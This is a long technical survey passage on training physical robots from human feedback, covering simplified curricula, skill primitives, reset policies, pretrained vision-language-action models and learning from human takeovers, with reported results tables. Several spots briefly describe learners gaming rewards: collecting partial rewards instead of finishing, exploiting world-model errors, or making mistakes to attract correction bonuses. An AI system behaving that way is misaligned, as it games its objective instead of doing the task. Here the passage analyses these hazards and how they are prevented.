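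Bieger and colleagues call this simplification. They recommend making the task harder when the learner has mastered the current level, and easier again if it starts making mistakes. They also suggest breaking a long task into parts. If a task has three stages and a beginner gets through each one 20% of the time, it completes the whole task 0.8% of the time, and its first success takes 125 attempts on average. If it practises each stage separately, it needs about five attempts to succeed at each stage, or 15 altogether.

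The learner still has to join the parts together. In Q-learning, the value of finishing the first part should depend on how much reward the second part will bring. If the trainer's reward for finishing the first part on its own was much larger or smaller than that, the learned values will be wrong for the whole task. The learner also has to remember the first part while it practises the second, which TAMER failed to do on the TurtleBot. Small rewards for partial progress can also lead the learner to keep collecting them instead of finishing the task, as with the positive circuits in Knox and Stone's maze. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may put off a certain win to capture more of them.

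Bieger and colleagues illustrated these methods with a simulated learner that had to cross a 15-by-15 grid, solve a small sliding puzzle, or do both in turn. With either easier starts or separate practice, the learner needed fewer steps to reach perfect behaviour (p < 0.0001). But they showed only positive results, and they stress that this was an illustration, not an experimental study. On a physical robot, a person would have to set up each easier starting position, which can make each reset more work even though the robot needs fewer attempts.

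### Ready-made skills

A robot arm that chooses its own motor commands has to learn to reach and grip before it can learn the task. Hiranaka, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback*, gave their arm five ready-made skills: reaching, picking up, placing, pushing and opening the gripper. The policy only had to choose a skill and its details, such as the position of the object to pick up. Each skill typically replaced around 100 low-level steps. In one task, the arm had to put a skillet on a stove, put a sausage in the skillet and then move the sausage into a bun. With these skills, that takes six choices instead of about 600 low-level steps.

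Their system, SEED, shows the trainer each choice before the arm moves. Marks on a camera image show where the arm would go, and she answers "good" or "bad". The arm carries out only the choices she approves. Knox and colleagues had hoped to do something similar with Nexi. Approving choices in advance removes the problem of late button presses, because each answer refers to a single choice on the screen. The trainer can also reject a bad choice with one key press, which avoids a failed attempt and a reset.

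SEED learns to predict the trainer's answers, as TAMER does, and adjusts the policy towards choices with higher predicted ratings. Nearly all the early answers are "bad", so once SEED has some good examples, it trains on equal numbers of good and bad ones. It also subtracts 0.1 from the reward when the chosen position is not near any object that matters for the task.

Hiranaka and colleagues compared SEED with MAPLE-aff, which has the same kind of skills but learns from programmed reward. In 250 choices, the physical arm picked up the skillet nine times on average with SEED and once with MAPLE-aff. Training with SEED was also about ten times faster, largely because the arm didn't carry out the choices the trainer rejected. The researchers didn't train MAPLE-aff on the full hot-dog task because of its low success rate and the danger.

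The researchers counted a safety violation whenever somebody had to press the emergency stop or reset the scene by hand. When the task was sweeping a toy into a dustpan, this happened after 8.5% of MAPLE-aff's decisions and 1.1% of SEED's. The rates were 1.2% and 0.4% for putting a toy in a drawer, and 3.5% and 0.5% for the hot dog task. TAMER, which had no skills, never completed any of the three tasks with the same amount of feedback. Its violation rates of 0.25% to 0.49% are for single low-level steps. Over 100 such steps, about the length of one skill, that averages between a quarter and half a violation.

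This is good evidence that skills help a beginner, though it comes from very few training runs. One person trained the arm twice on each task, and the second run went much better than the first. Hiranaka and colleagues attribute the improvement to the trainer's practice. The method also requires an engineer to write the skills and set up cameras that locate every object. With these five skills, the arm could learn to tidy a table but not to unscrew a jar.

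### A few demonstrations

In Chisari's study, ten demonstrations brought a simulated arm to success rates of 20% to 78% before any trainer gave feedback. At 20%, with 30 seconds per attempt, the first success takes two and a half minutes on average, compared with 50 minutes at 1%. A person who can steer the robot can therefore get it past the stage when successes are rarest in well under an hour.

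Demonstrations cover only the states that the person visited. A small error takes the robot slightly off the demonstrated path, where its next action is likely to be worse, and the errors build up. Imitation alone also can't make the robot better than its demonstrations, so it needs practice with feedback to surpass them.

A learner that chooses actions by their estimated values can also fail to benefit from being steered. Bieger and colleagues took control of their Q-learner and made it perform the right actions, which greatly shortened its training. They point out that this works only if the true value of the right action is higher than the initial values of the others. Suppose the right action is really worth 5 and every untried action starts at 10 to encourage exploration. After enough steering, the learner's estimate for the right action falls towards 5, so when the tutor stops steering,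 the learner picks an action still valued at 10.

### Practice in simulation

In simulation, a reset takes no effort and a fall breaks nothing. This is why Ha and colleagues used a simulator to compare safety rules, even though they trained the Minitaur entirely in the real world. Engineers can also train a policy in simulation first and continue on the physical robot, but its performance often drops sharply at the switch. A movement that worked in simulation can fail on the real robot because of differences in friction, weight or motor response. Engineers reduce the problem by measuring the physical robot more accurately, or by varying these properties in simulation so that the policy doesn't depend on exact values.

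Some surfaces are hard to simulate, which is partly why Ha and colleagues trained their robot on a real memory-foam mattress and on doormats with crevices that caught its feet. The robot learned to lift its feet higher on the mattress and to shake a leg free when it got stuck in a doormat.

Another kind of simulator, called a world model, learns from recordings to predict what will happen next. A policy trained in one may learn to exploit the model's errors, for example by using a grip that works only because the model's estimate of friction is wrong. *Physical AI*, a 2026 survey of this field, recommends world models for generating extra practice and predicting risks, but not as a substitute for tests on the robot or for independent safety mechanisms.

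Simulation also helps less with human reward than with programmed reward. A computer can run a simulated arm many times faster than real time, but a person can't judge it at that speed. Hiranaka and colleagues therefore used a program in place of the trainer in their simulated experiments. Such a program needs a written definition of good behaviour, and human reward is most useful for tasks where nobody can write one.

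### Learning to undo

The preparations described so far reduce failed attempts, but each attempt can still end with a reset. Eysenbach and colleagues proposed training two policies together. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy, which has its own reward, tries to return everything to the starting position. Both learn from the same experience.

The reset policy also acts as a safety check. Before the robot carries out an action from the forward policy, the program checks the reset policy's value for that action. If a successful reset earns 1 and anything else earns 0, this value is roughly the probability that the robot can still reset. If it is below a threshold, the program cancels the action and the reset policy takes over. A person has to help only when the reset policy has failed a set number of times in a row. Value estimates for unfamiliar states are unreliable, so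 the program uses 20 value functions instead of one.

Eysenbach and colleagues tested this only in simulation, counting how often a person would have had to step in. When the task was to push a puck to a target, the robot learned somewhat more slowly than one that was reset after every episode, but it eventually reached the same reward with half as many manual resets. A running robot that could fall off a cliff needed only about a tenth as many resets and ended up with a higher reward, because it spent less time stuck at the bottom.

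Giving the reset policy more chances further reduced the number of manual resets. With one chance, the puck task needed 64% fewer than it would have with a reset after every episode. With four chances, the number fell by another factor of 2.5, to about 14% of the every-episode total, but the reward dropped by up to a quarter. The robot learns nothing while it keeps trying to undo something irreversible.

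Undoing can also create easier starting positions. In another task, the robot had to put a peg in a hole and got a reward only when the peg was in. Eysenbach and colleagues started with the peg in the hole and had the forward policy pull it out and the reset policy put it back. At first, the safety check stopped the forward policy when the peg had barely moved, so putting it back was easy. As the reset policy improved, the check let the peg move further from the hole. This robot learned the task, while one that practised only insertion from outside the hole never did.

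The method is seriously limited for a beginner because the robot can't predict that a state is irreversible until it has been in that state, or a similar one, and needed rescuing. The method also treats every rescue as equally bad, whether the robot has pushed a block out of reach or broken a wine glass. On a physical robot, the program must also work out from sensor readings whether the reset has succeeded.

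### Walking back and forth on a mattress

Ha and colleagues found a simpler solution for walking. If a robot learns only to walk forwards, somebody has to carry it back repeatedly. They trained the Minitaur to walk forwards and backwards, with a separate policy for each direction. Before each attempt, the program chose whichever direction pointed towards the middle of the training area. This worked even with poor policies, because the robot could usually move at least a centimetre in the right direction after 10 to 20 attempts. When it fell, a hand-written routine stood it up again. This took more than 12 seconds, longer than an attempt.

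| Surface | Training time for both directions | Resets by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Flat floor, 5 by 2 metres | 1.5 hours | None in two runs, two in the third |
| Foam mattress, 1.85 by 1.3 metres | 5.5 hours | 20 to 30 |
| Doormats, 2.4 by 2.4 metres | 4.5 hours | 20 to 30 |

An earlier system had needed two hours and more than a hundred manual resets to learn to walk in a single direction on flat ground. On the harder surfaces, a person still had to help every 9 to 17 minutes, mainly because the training areas were smaller and the robot left them more often. A program calculated the reward from the robot's measured movement, so nobody had to judge the walking. The method suits walking because the robot can go back by walking in the opposite direction, but it can't undo an action like cracking an egg.

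*ReBound* notes that researchers have since used robots that undo their own actions to insert cables, handle objects with robot hands and move objects around a room. In *CRONOS* (2026), a set of tests for robots that learn without regular resets, robots learned less from the same amount of practice when people reset the scene less often. Returning only the arm to its usual starting position, which the robot can do without help, raised one policy's success rate by 25 percentage points, or by 10 points when the intervals between full resets were eight times as long. This policy had first learned from recordings that mostly began with the arm in the same position, so it did worse when an attempt began with the arm elsewhere.

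AI coding agents can also write the reset routine. In *ENPIRE* (2026), an NVIDIA project, they wrote reset routines for robots, including one for a task in which the robot had to plug a graphics card into a motherboard. The routine finds the card and its slot in the camera image, grips the card and pulls it out, checks the grip by measuring the force on the motors, and carries the card back to its starting place. If a step fails, it tries again. The robot doesn't have to learn to undo the task, but it must already be able to remove a graphics card without breaking it.

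### Starting from a pretrained policy

A trainer can avoid most of the beginner stage by starting with a robot that already has some general ability, such as one controlled by a vision-language-action model. This is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. Its makers train it on recordings of many robots doing many tasks, so the trainer only has to teach it her own task.

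The robotics company Physical Intelligence published a detailed example in November 2025. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a model of the same name that controls two robot arms using three cameras. Its training combines demonstrations, success marks and takeovers:

1. The company trains the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots.
2. People demonstrate the new task, and the model learns to imitate them.
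3. The robot attempts the task. A person marks each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct mistakes.
4. A value function learns from all the attempts so far to predict how many steps remain until success. The program uses it to label each action as better or worse than usual.
5. The model trains again on all the data, with these labels as part of its input. On the robot, it always receives the label for a better action. Steps 3 to 5 can then be repeated.

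The program calculates the labels from each action's advantage. Each step earns a reward of −1, so a state with 1,000 steps to go has a value of −1,000. If the value function predicts 50 steps later that 930 remain, the robot has got 70 steps closer in 50 steps, and the advantage of its action is 70 − 50 = 20. If 980 remained, the advantage would be −30. The program sets a threshold for each task so that about 40% of the new data counts as better, and it always counts the expert's corrections as better. The model can thus learn from a success mark at the end of an attempt which movements along the way were worth repeating, without the trainer having to judge each one.

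The company's own figures show how much practice this took and what it achieved. Throughput here means the number of successful attempts per hour:

| Task | Attempts without takeovers | Attempts with takeovers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Throughput up by 50%, success above 90% |
| Folding 11 kinds of laundry | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
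| Making a double espresso | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved, success above 90% |
| Assembling boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each round | Throughput doubled, about 90% success at folding and at labelling in time |

The company measured the laundry result on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. All the gains are relative to the same model after pretraining and demonstrations. On T-shirts and shorts, that model's success rate was already close to the maximum, so it had skipped the beginner stage, and further practice mainly made it faster. Amin and colleagues also report that the robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours without interruption.

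It is harder to tell how much work people did. Amin and colleagues describe the 600 box attempts as autonomous in one place and as demonstrations in another. In another test, the robot learned to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up and succeeded 97% of the time. They say it learned this without any takeovers, but an appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for that experiment.

Even on the lower reading, people did a lot of work, marking results, resetting scenes and correcting mistakes throughout. The 843 espresso attempts would take up to 47 hours of robot time if none ran past the 200-second limit used in the tests. One round of box assembly, at up to ten minutes per attempt, would take up to 160 hours spread over three robots. The pretraining took far more human work. At 2,000 working hours a year, every 10,000 hours of demonstrations would take one person five years of full-time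 work, although a company can reuse those recordings for every new task.

Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their robot explores very little. It mostly repeats what it can already do, with some random variation, and relies on takeovers to find anything new. They consider this reasonable because the model behaves sensibly from the start. The method therefore avoids the beginner stage and offers little help with a robot that still moves at random.

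The paper also appeared in the proceedings of the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026, where Amin and colleagues repeat the main claims, but this isn't an independent replication. Physical Intelligence has published results on its own website from a partner company, Weave, whose robots handle laundry. Adding Weave's data to the pretraining halved the number of times a person had to step in per load, but this result is for π0.6, the earlier model without reinforcement learning.

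In *Find Something You Can't Do*, a university-led team (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5, an older model from the same company, on eight tasks such as putting a cube in a bowl. People judged 55% of its attempts successful before it had any practice. This supports the idea that a pretrained policy can skip the beginner stage outside the company that made it, but only for tasks within its range. The team chose tasks that the model could already do to some extent, and they supplied demonstrations for the practice that followed.

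The FIND system avoids resets by choosing the next task to suit the scene. If the cube is in the bowl, the robot can practise taking it out. An AI model identifies the possible tasks from the camera image. The program then favours the tasks the robot does badly, weighting each by its failure rate over the last 20 attempts. If three tasks are possible and the robot succeeds at them 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, the weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. The program will choose the hardest task 57% of the time and the easiest only 7%. A small minimum weight keeps mastered tasks in rotation, so that the program can detect if the robot gets worse at them.

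FIND leaves π0.5 unchanged and trains a second, smaller policy that adds limited corrections to its movements. These corrections start at zero, so the robot begins practice no worse than before. The success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%. In a typical run, the robot made 456 attempts in six hours, and a person had to restore the scene 30 times, or once every 12 minutes. If the scene had needed restoring after every attempt, someone would have had to do it about every 47 seconds. People still had to list the tasks in advance and specify which scenes allowed each one.

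## Taking over when the robot goes wrong

A robot that starts from a pretrained policy still makes mistakes. In Physical Intelligence's espresso task, experts took over in about half of the practice attempts. Suppose a trainer sees a robot arm carry a plug past its socket and towards a glass. If she presses "bad", the arm keeps moving towards the glass. If she takes the controls instead, the moment she steps in shows when the attempt went wrong, and each step she steers gives the robot an example of a better action in that position. She also brings the arm back above the socket, so the attempt can continue without anyone resetting the scene.

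Methods that learn from takeovers differ mainly in what they assume about the trainer. The oldest assume that the trainer's corrections are good, but recent measurements suggest that they often aren't.

### Corrections as demonstrations

When a policy only copies demonstrations, its errors build up, and in the worst case the total error grows with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts on its own policy, and an expert says what she would have done in each state it reached. The program adds her answers to the demonstrations, trains the policy again and repeats the cycle. The total error then grows only in proportion to the task's length. The method worked well in a racing game with a human expert and in Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as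 the expert.

DAgger is awkward for a person because she has to give the right action without being in control. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that this can be unsafe and that it makes her answers worse, because the car she is steering doesn't respond as she expects. In their "human-gated" (HG) version, the person decides when to take over and has full control until she hands it back. On simulated and real driving tasks, this worked better than either DAgger or copying demonstrations alone.

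A robot could also decide when to ask for help. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) argue in *Learning from Interventions* that answering sudden requests for single actions is harder on a person than steering continuously for a while.

### One takeover, second by second

Suppose the arm with the plug makes one movement a second. It starts to drift in second 3, and the trainer takes over at the start of second 5. The table compares HG-DAgger with two methods that also use the timing of the takeover, Spencer's Expert Intervention Learning and RLIF (Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback).

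| Second | What happens | HG-DAgger | Expert Intervention Learning | RLIF reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Robot moves towards the socket | Stores nothing | Good enough | 0 |
| 3 | Robot drifts left | Stores nothing | Good enough | 0 |
| 4 | Robot drifts further, towards the glass | Stores nothing | Leads to a bad state | −1 |
| 5 | Trainer takes over and lifts the arm | Stores her action to copy | Good action, on the way back to a good state | 0 |
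| 6 | Trainer steers right and lets go | Stores her action to copy | Good action, on the way back to a good state | 0 |
| 7 and 8 | Robot lowers the plug into the socket | Stores nothing | Good enough | 0 |

HG-DAgger trains the robot on two of the eight seconds. The robot learns to lift the arm and steer right when it is near the glass, but not to avoid drifting there.

Expert Intervention Learning treats the trainer's silence as approval. Its goal is a robot that does well enough for her to leave it alone. The program turns each entry in the table into a constraint on the value function, so that a threshold separates what she tolerated from the state where she stepped in. Spencer and colleagues report that, in tests on a simulated and a real vehicle, the program learned to avoid collisions from scratch with a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute. That minute includes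 only the time the expert spent steering. She also had to watch the rest of the time, because her silence is informative only if she is paying attention. Even an attentive trainer approves some mistakes by staying silent, such as the drift in second 3.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) assumes less about the trainer. The program gives −1 to the last step before a takeover and 0 to everything else, including the correction. It then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find behaviour that avoids takeovers. With a discount factor of 0.9, the drift in second 4 gets a value of −1, the drift in second 3 gets −0.9 and the movement in second 2 gets −0.81. Once the robot discovers that going straight in second 3 avoids the takeover, the value of the movement in second 2 rises to 0, and only the drift keeps a negative value.

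This matters when the correction is a poor example. Luo and colleagues describe a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to slam on the brakes, while a car that avoids takeovers can learn to slow down earlier.

### When the trainer judges better than she steers

RLIF is useful if the trainer can recognise a mistake better than she can correct it. To test this, Luo and colleagues simulated trainers who steered badly but judged well. Such a trainer usually took over when an accurate value function rated her action clearly above the robot's. In the results for the weakest trainers, a score of 100 is the level of a good reference policy:

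| Simulated task | Trainer's own score | HG-DAgger | RLIF, well-timed takeovers | RLIF, takeovers at random moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on two legs | About 20 | 12 | 103 | 19 |
| Hopping | About 15 | 25 | 108 | 75 |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | About 10 | 29 | 64 | 28 |

With well-timed takeovers, the robot far surpassed its trainer. Random timing removed most of the benefit on two of the three tasks, so the robot learned mainly from when the trainer took over. RLIF also did worse when Luo and colleagues made the simulated trainer's judgement less accurate.

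They support this with a mathematical limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. If V stands for the value of a policy, then under their assumptions about when the trainer steps in

V(best) − V(learned) ≤ min[V(best) − V(judgement), V(best) − V(steering)] + δε/(1 − γ)

V(judgement) is the value of the policy she judges by, and V(steering) is the value of the one she steers by. The last term grows with δ, the margin by which her action must be better before she steps in, and with ε, which measures how often the learned policy's actions differ from hers. Suppose the best policy has a value of 10, the policy she judges by has a value of 9, and the one she steers by has a value of 4. The limit is then 1 plus the last term for RLIF, and 6 plus the same term for DAgger, because DAgger learns only from her steering.

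RLIF also worked on a physical arm with an expert user. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and succeeded every time after 20 minutes, including resets. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success. The trainer still has to take over when the robot makes no progress, as well as when it makes mistakes. If she leaves an idle robot alone, it gets the same reward of 0 as one that is working.

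### HIL-SERL: perfect scores in a few hours

HIL-SERL combined takeovers with a success mark. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train one or two robot arms on assembly work that had seemed too difficult for reinforcement learning on physical robots. The trainer prepares and trains the robot as follows:

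1. She steers the robot through the task to collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of anything else. This takes about five minutes. A program learns from the images to detect success, and from then on supplies a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.
2. She gives 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a store called the demonstration buffer.
3. The robot practises, and its own steps go into a second store, the practice buffer.
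4. When it gets stuck or is about to do something it can't recover from, she takes over with a SpaceMouse, a knob that she can push and twist in any direction. Her corrections go into both buffers.
5. The learning program takes half of each batch of training data from each buffer and updates the policy while the robot keeps practising.

The program takes half its training data from each buffer so that the robot's failures don't outnumber the trainer's examples. If the demonstration buffer holds 2,500 steps and the practice buffer 25,000, the program uses each demonstration step ten times as often as each practice step. The data come from the trainer, the current policy and many older versions of it, so the algorithm has to be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions the current policy didn't choose. It updates the values of stored actions much as Q-learning did for Sophie, the simulated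 kitchen robot, but it uses the value of the action the current policy would choose next instead of the highest value available. It then adjusts the policy towards actions with higher values. A correction therefore influences the robot more when it seems to lead to better results, and the robot can drop the trainer's method when it finds a better one. A controller also limits the force of each movement so that random early actions don't break the parts.

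Luo and colleagues compared the results with imitation of the same amount of human data:

| Task | Training time | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per attempt, imitation | Time per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 h | 79% | 100% | 6.7 s | 3.3 s |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
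| Clipping a cable in place | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Shelf, one side panel | 2 h | 77% | 100% | 6.5 s | 2.7 s |
| Shelf, other side panel | 1.75 h | 79% | 100% | 5.0 s | 2.4 s |
| Shelf, top panel | 1 h | 35% | 100% | 8.9 s | 2.4 s |
| Fitting a car dashboard with two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Handing an object from arm to arm | 2.5 h | 79% | 100% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
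| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

The robot also assembled the whole shelf in ten out of ten attempts, compared with one out of ten for imitation. Luo and colleagues report that training usually took 1 to 2.5 hours, but the timing belt task took six. The ten policies in the table took 21.5 hours in total, and a person supervised the practice. In another task, the arm used a whip to knock one block out of a Jenga tower. The trainer gave 30 demonstrations but no corrections, because a person can't correct the whip's motion mid-stroke.

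The trainer took over often at first and less often as the robot improved. This is weaker evidence of progress than it sounds, because reducing the takeovers was part of the procedure. A trainer can lower the number just by waiting longer before she steps in. How often the robot succeeds without help is a better measure.

How the trainer takes over also affects learning. Luo and colleagues found that the robot improved faster when the trainer made specific corrections and let it explore in between. They warn against repeatedly steering the robot all the way to success, especially early on. When the trainer does this, the value function predicts success from positions where the robot succeeded only with her help, which can make training unstable.

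Researchers have since built on this system. According to *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026), ConRFT combines imitation with value learning to train vision-language-action models, HAPO uses takeovers to steer such models away from unwanted movements, and RaC trains robots to recover from mistakes in long tasks. Newer methods also use HIL-SERL as a baseline. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for instance, compares its method with HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger on five physical tasks.

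HIL-SERL's perfect scores also haven't carried over to less restricted tasks. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) let objects move up to 30 centimetres along each axis, compared with less than 10 in earlier work, and didn't restrict how the arm could turn. In their tests, HIL-SERL never succeeded in hanging a decorative knot on a hook, even after 65 minutes of training.

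### How good human corrections are

HIL-SERL uses skilful and clumsy corrections in the same way. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) measured how good corrections are. Eight people familiar with steering robots supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while HIL-SERL trained it. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 steps, and the participants steered about 40,000 of them.

To judge the corrections, the researchers trained a separate policy and value function for each task. They then compared the value of the trainer's action with that of the action the robot would have taken. The trainer's action was better in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant.

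They also estimated how far each action delayed the task:

delay ratio = steps to the goal after this action / steps to the goal after the best action

The average ratio was 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for demonstrations. If the best action would reach the goal in 20 steps, these ratios correspond to about 63 and 38 steps. Overall, 83% of takeovers made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30.1% left the robot further from the goal than before. Corrections may be worse than demonstrations because the trainer has to start from wherever the robot got stuck.

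These measurements probably understate people's skill somewhat. The reference value function is an estimate and may undervalue a different but workable approach, such as gripping an object from the other side. Participants watched the arm on a screen and could control only its position and gripper. Still, a program that copies every correction would copy many detours.

People took over after the robot had made no progress for a while, which differs from what earlier simulations had assumed. The robot's action just before a takeover was about as good as its actions at other times. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated trainer that takes over when the robot has made too little progress over the last nine steps. It predicted 61% of the real takeovers, while a simulated trainer that responds to single bad actions predicted 45%. But only 17.5% of the takeovers it predicted matched real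 ones.

This weakens the case for RLIF, because its best simulated results came from a trainer who responded to single bad actions. When four people supervised two simulated tasks, neither RLIF nor HIL-SERL learned the easier task within 8,000 steps or the harder one within 12,000.

### A bonus for being corrected

Q-OIL treats a correction as a hint about where to explore. Every step under the trainer's control earns a small bonus (0.025 in the main experiments), and training also gives a low weight to copying her actions. The bonus makes the robot try similar actions. If those actions don't lead to success, the task's own reward eventually outweighs the bonus. As takeovers become rarer, they make up a smaller share of the stored data, so the bonus gradually loses its influence.

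The bonus could easily reward mistakes. Suppose the robot makes a mistake, and the trainer then steers for ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the ten bonuses add up to about 0.24. A standard value function would add almost all of this to the value of the mistake, because the mistake led to the takeover, and the robot would learn to make mistakes so that the trainer takes over.

Teegavarapu and colleagues prevent this with two value functions. The first counts only the task's reward. The second adds a bonus of 0.025 for each step the trainer steered, but takes the value of everything after that step from the first, so each corrected step gets the bonus only once and none of it passes back to the mistake before it. In simulation, success stayed about the same for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5 with this separation, but fell as the bonus grew without it.

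With the four human supervisors, Q-OIL had the highest success rate of the six methods. On three tasks with a physical arm, its success rate was 10 to 50% higher than the alternatives' with almost 30% less human effort, but only one person trained the arm. The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve pretrained policies for two arms. The robot put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, while the best alternative never succeeded. The trainer intervened 17 times instead of 36. When pouring coffee beans, the robot succeeded 70% of the time instead of 30%, but with only ten attempts each.

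Q-OIL had its largest advantage with the weakest trainers. When Teegavarapu and colleagues simulated perfect corrections, most methods learned quickly, and HG-DAgger was competitive.

### Following the trainer where she is consistent

A person may pick up an object the same way every time but fumble differently each time she tries to hang it on a small hook. Zhao and colleagues use this difference in a method called SiLRI. One network learns from her demonstrations and corrections what she typically does in each state, and how much her actions vary. The program allows the policy to differ from her average action by an amount that grows with this variation. If the policy goes beyond that, the weight on imitation, λ, rises for that state. The policy then minimises

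[−value of its action + λ × squared distance from her average action] / (λ + 1)

Imitation gets three quarters of the weight when λ is 3 and just under a quarter when λ is 0.3. In the tests, the average λ rose above 1 early in training and later settled around 0.3, so the robot came to rely less on the trainer. The method can't detect a trainer who makes the same mistake every time, because it measures consistency rather than quality.

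Zhao and colleagues tried SiLRI on eight tasks with two kinds of robot arm. It opened a cabinet with about 90% success after 15 minutes of training, 10 to 20 minutes sooner than ConRFT and HIL-SERL. HG-DAgger, an imitation method, did noticeably better than the others in the first ten minutes but had trouble keeping its success rate high. On the knot task, its success rate dropped to 40% during training as poor corrections accumulated, while SiLRI reached a steady 100% after 60 minutes.

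A learned routine can also be brittle. When someone moved a bin just as the arm was about to close it, HG-DAgger's success rate fell from 93% to 7%, and SiLRI's from 100% to 93%. Each figure comes from 15 attempts. On the knot task, SiLRI's rate fell from 100% to 53%.

One practised and one unpractised operator trained the arm to push a T-shaped block, in a test of how much skill matters. The practised operator needed 99 steps per attempt and the other 125. SiLRI reached about 74% success across the two operators, compared with 63% for HG-DAgger, whose results varied more. Two people with one run each can't show much about trainers in general.

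Zhao and colleagues found that the timing of takeovers mattered for every reinforcement learning method they tried, and that stepping in for every small mistake slowed learning. They gave their operators these rules:

1. Steer the whole task for the first three to five episodes.
2. When the robot then goes badly off course, let it explore until time runs out.
3. If it goes badly wrong twice at the same point, step in earlier in the next episode, where the error begins.
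4. After five failures in a row, steer one complete episode.

Operators couldn't follow the rules exactly, and the second rule is safe only if the robot can't leave a protected area. The rules also make some of the silence in the data deliberate, and Expert Intervention Learning would wrongly count that silence as approval.

### Comparing her action with the robot's

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, keep both actions when a takeover happens: the one the trainer took and the one the robot was about to take. The program treats her choice as a preference between them. It moves the policy towards her action and away from the rejected one, with a strength that depends on a gate. The gate's target is

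1 / (1 + e^−A)

where A is the value of her action minus the value of what the robot would do now. If her action is worth 0.5 more, the target is 0.62. If the two are equally good it is 0.5, and if the robot's is worth 0.5 more it is 0.38. As the robot catches up with her, her old corrections count for less. They never stop counting altogether, though. Success pays only 1, so the difference rarely goes much beyond 1 in either direction, and the target mostly stays between 0.27 and 0.73. In states where nobody took over, the program pushes the gate towards zero.

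Mo and colleagues compared their method with SiLRI and the older methods. In the success rates without human help below, the first four tasks are from Zhao's study and the last three from Mo's:

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a bin | 93% | 93% | 100% | Not tested |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 53% | 27% | 67% | Not tested |
| Hanging a knot | 53% | 0% | 100% | Not tested |
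| Picking up a spoon | 87% | 47% | 87% | Not tested |
| Pressing a bell | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Pushing a ball | 26% | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Moving a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 66% | 68% |

Both teams found that their own method did at least as well as the alternatives on every task. In Mo's study, SiLRI did respectably on the harder tasks, but not as well as in its inventors' tests. OHP-RL had a clear lead only on the ball task.

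OHP-RL's advantage is larger when corrections are rough. In a second version of the sandbag task, the trainer only moved the arm away from danger, without putting it back on course. SiLRI's success rate dropped from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. A preference for the trainer's action over the robot's is still correct when that action was only safe, whereas a robot that imitates the trainer copies the detour.

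Most of the gate's benefit may come from restricting the trainer's influence to the states where she took over. On the bell task, a gate fixed at 0.5 everywhere reduced success to 76%. A gate with a target of 0.5 at every takeover and zero elsewhere still gave 100% success, and attempts took only about half a second longer. Mo and colleagues tested this on their easiest task, and they say learning gets harder as tasks get longer or success becomes harder to recognise.

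### Taking over a humanoid

Taking over a humanoid robot is harder than steering an arm with a knob. *ROVE* (2026), a project by the Chinese company XPENG Robotics and three universities, uses a humanoid with dexterous hands, and each action consists of 50 numbers. When the robot is about to fail, a supervisor pauses it. An operator with a virtual reality headset and a motion-capture system then copies the robot's posture as closely as possible before the supervisor hands over control. Even skilled operators hesitate at first, pull a hand back or need to get used to the robot's position.

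*ROVE* therefore divides each of these attempts into the robot's own part, the operator's adaptation and the recovery. Each step gives a reward of −1, while a failure or the end of the adaptation gives −500. If the operator needs 40 steps to adapt and another 200 to finish, the total reward is −738 from the start of the takeover but −199 from the start of the recovery. The value function learns to assign low values to the near-failure and the hesitation, and high values to the recovery.

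The value function also gives more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones. Suppose the same state led equally often to totals of −200 and −700. The average is −450, but if outcomes above the estimate count nine times as much as those below it, the estimate becomes −250. It then reflects what a good recovery can achieve, even if the operator often fumbles. The program marks the 30% of actions with the highest advantage as good and trains the policy to prefer them. An expert's corrections count as good only if they fall within that 30%, whereas Physical Intelligence's method always counts them as good.

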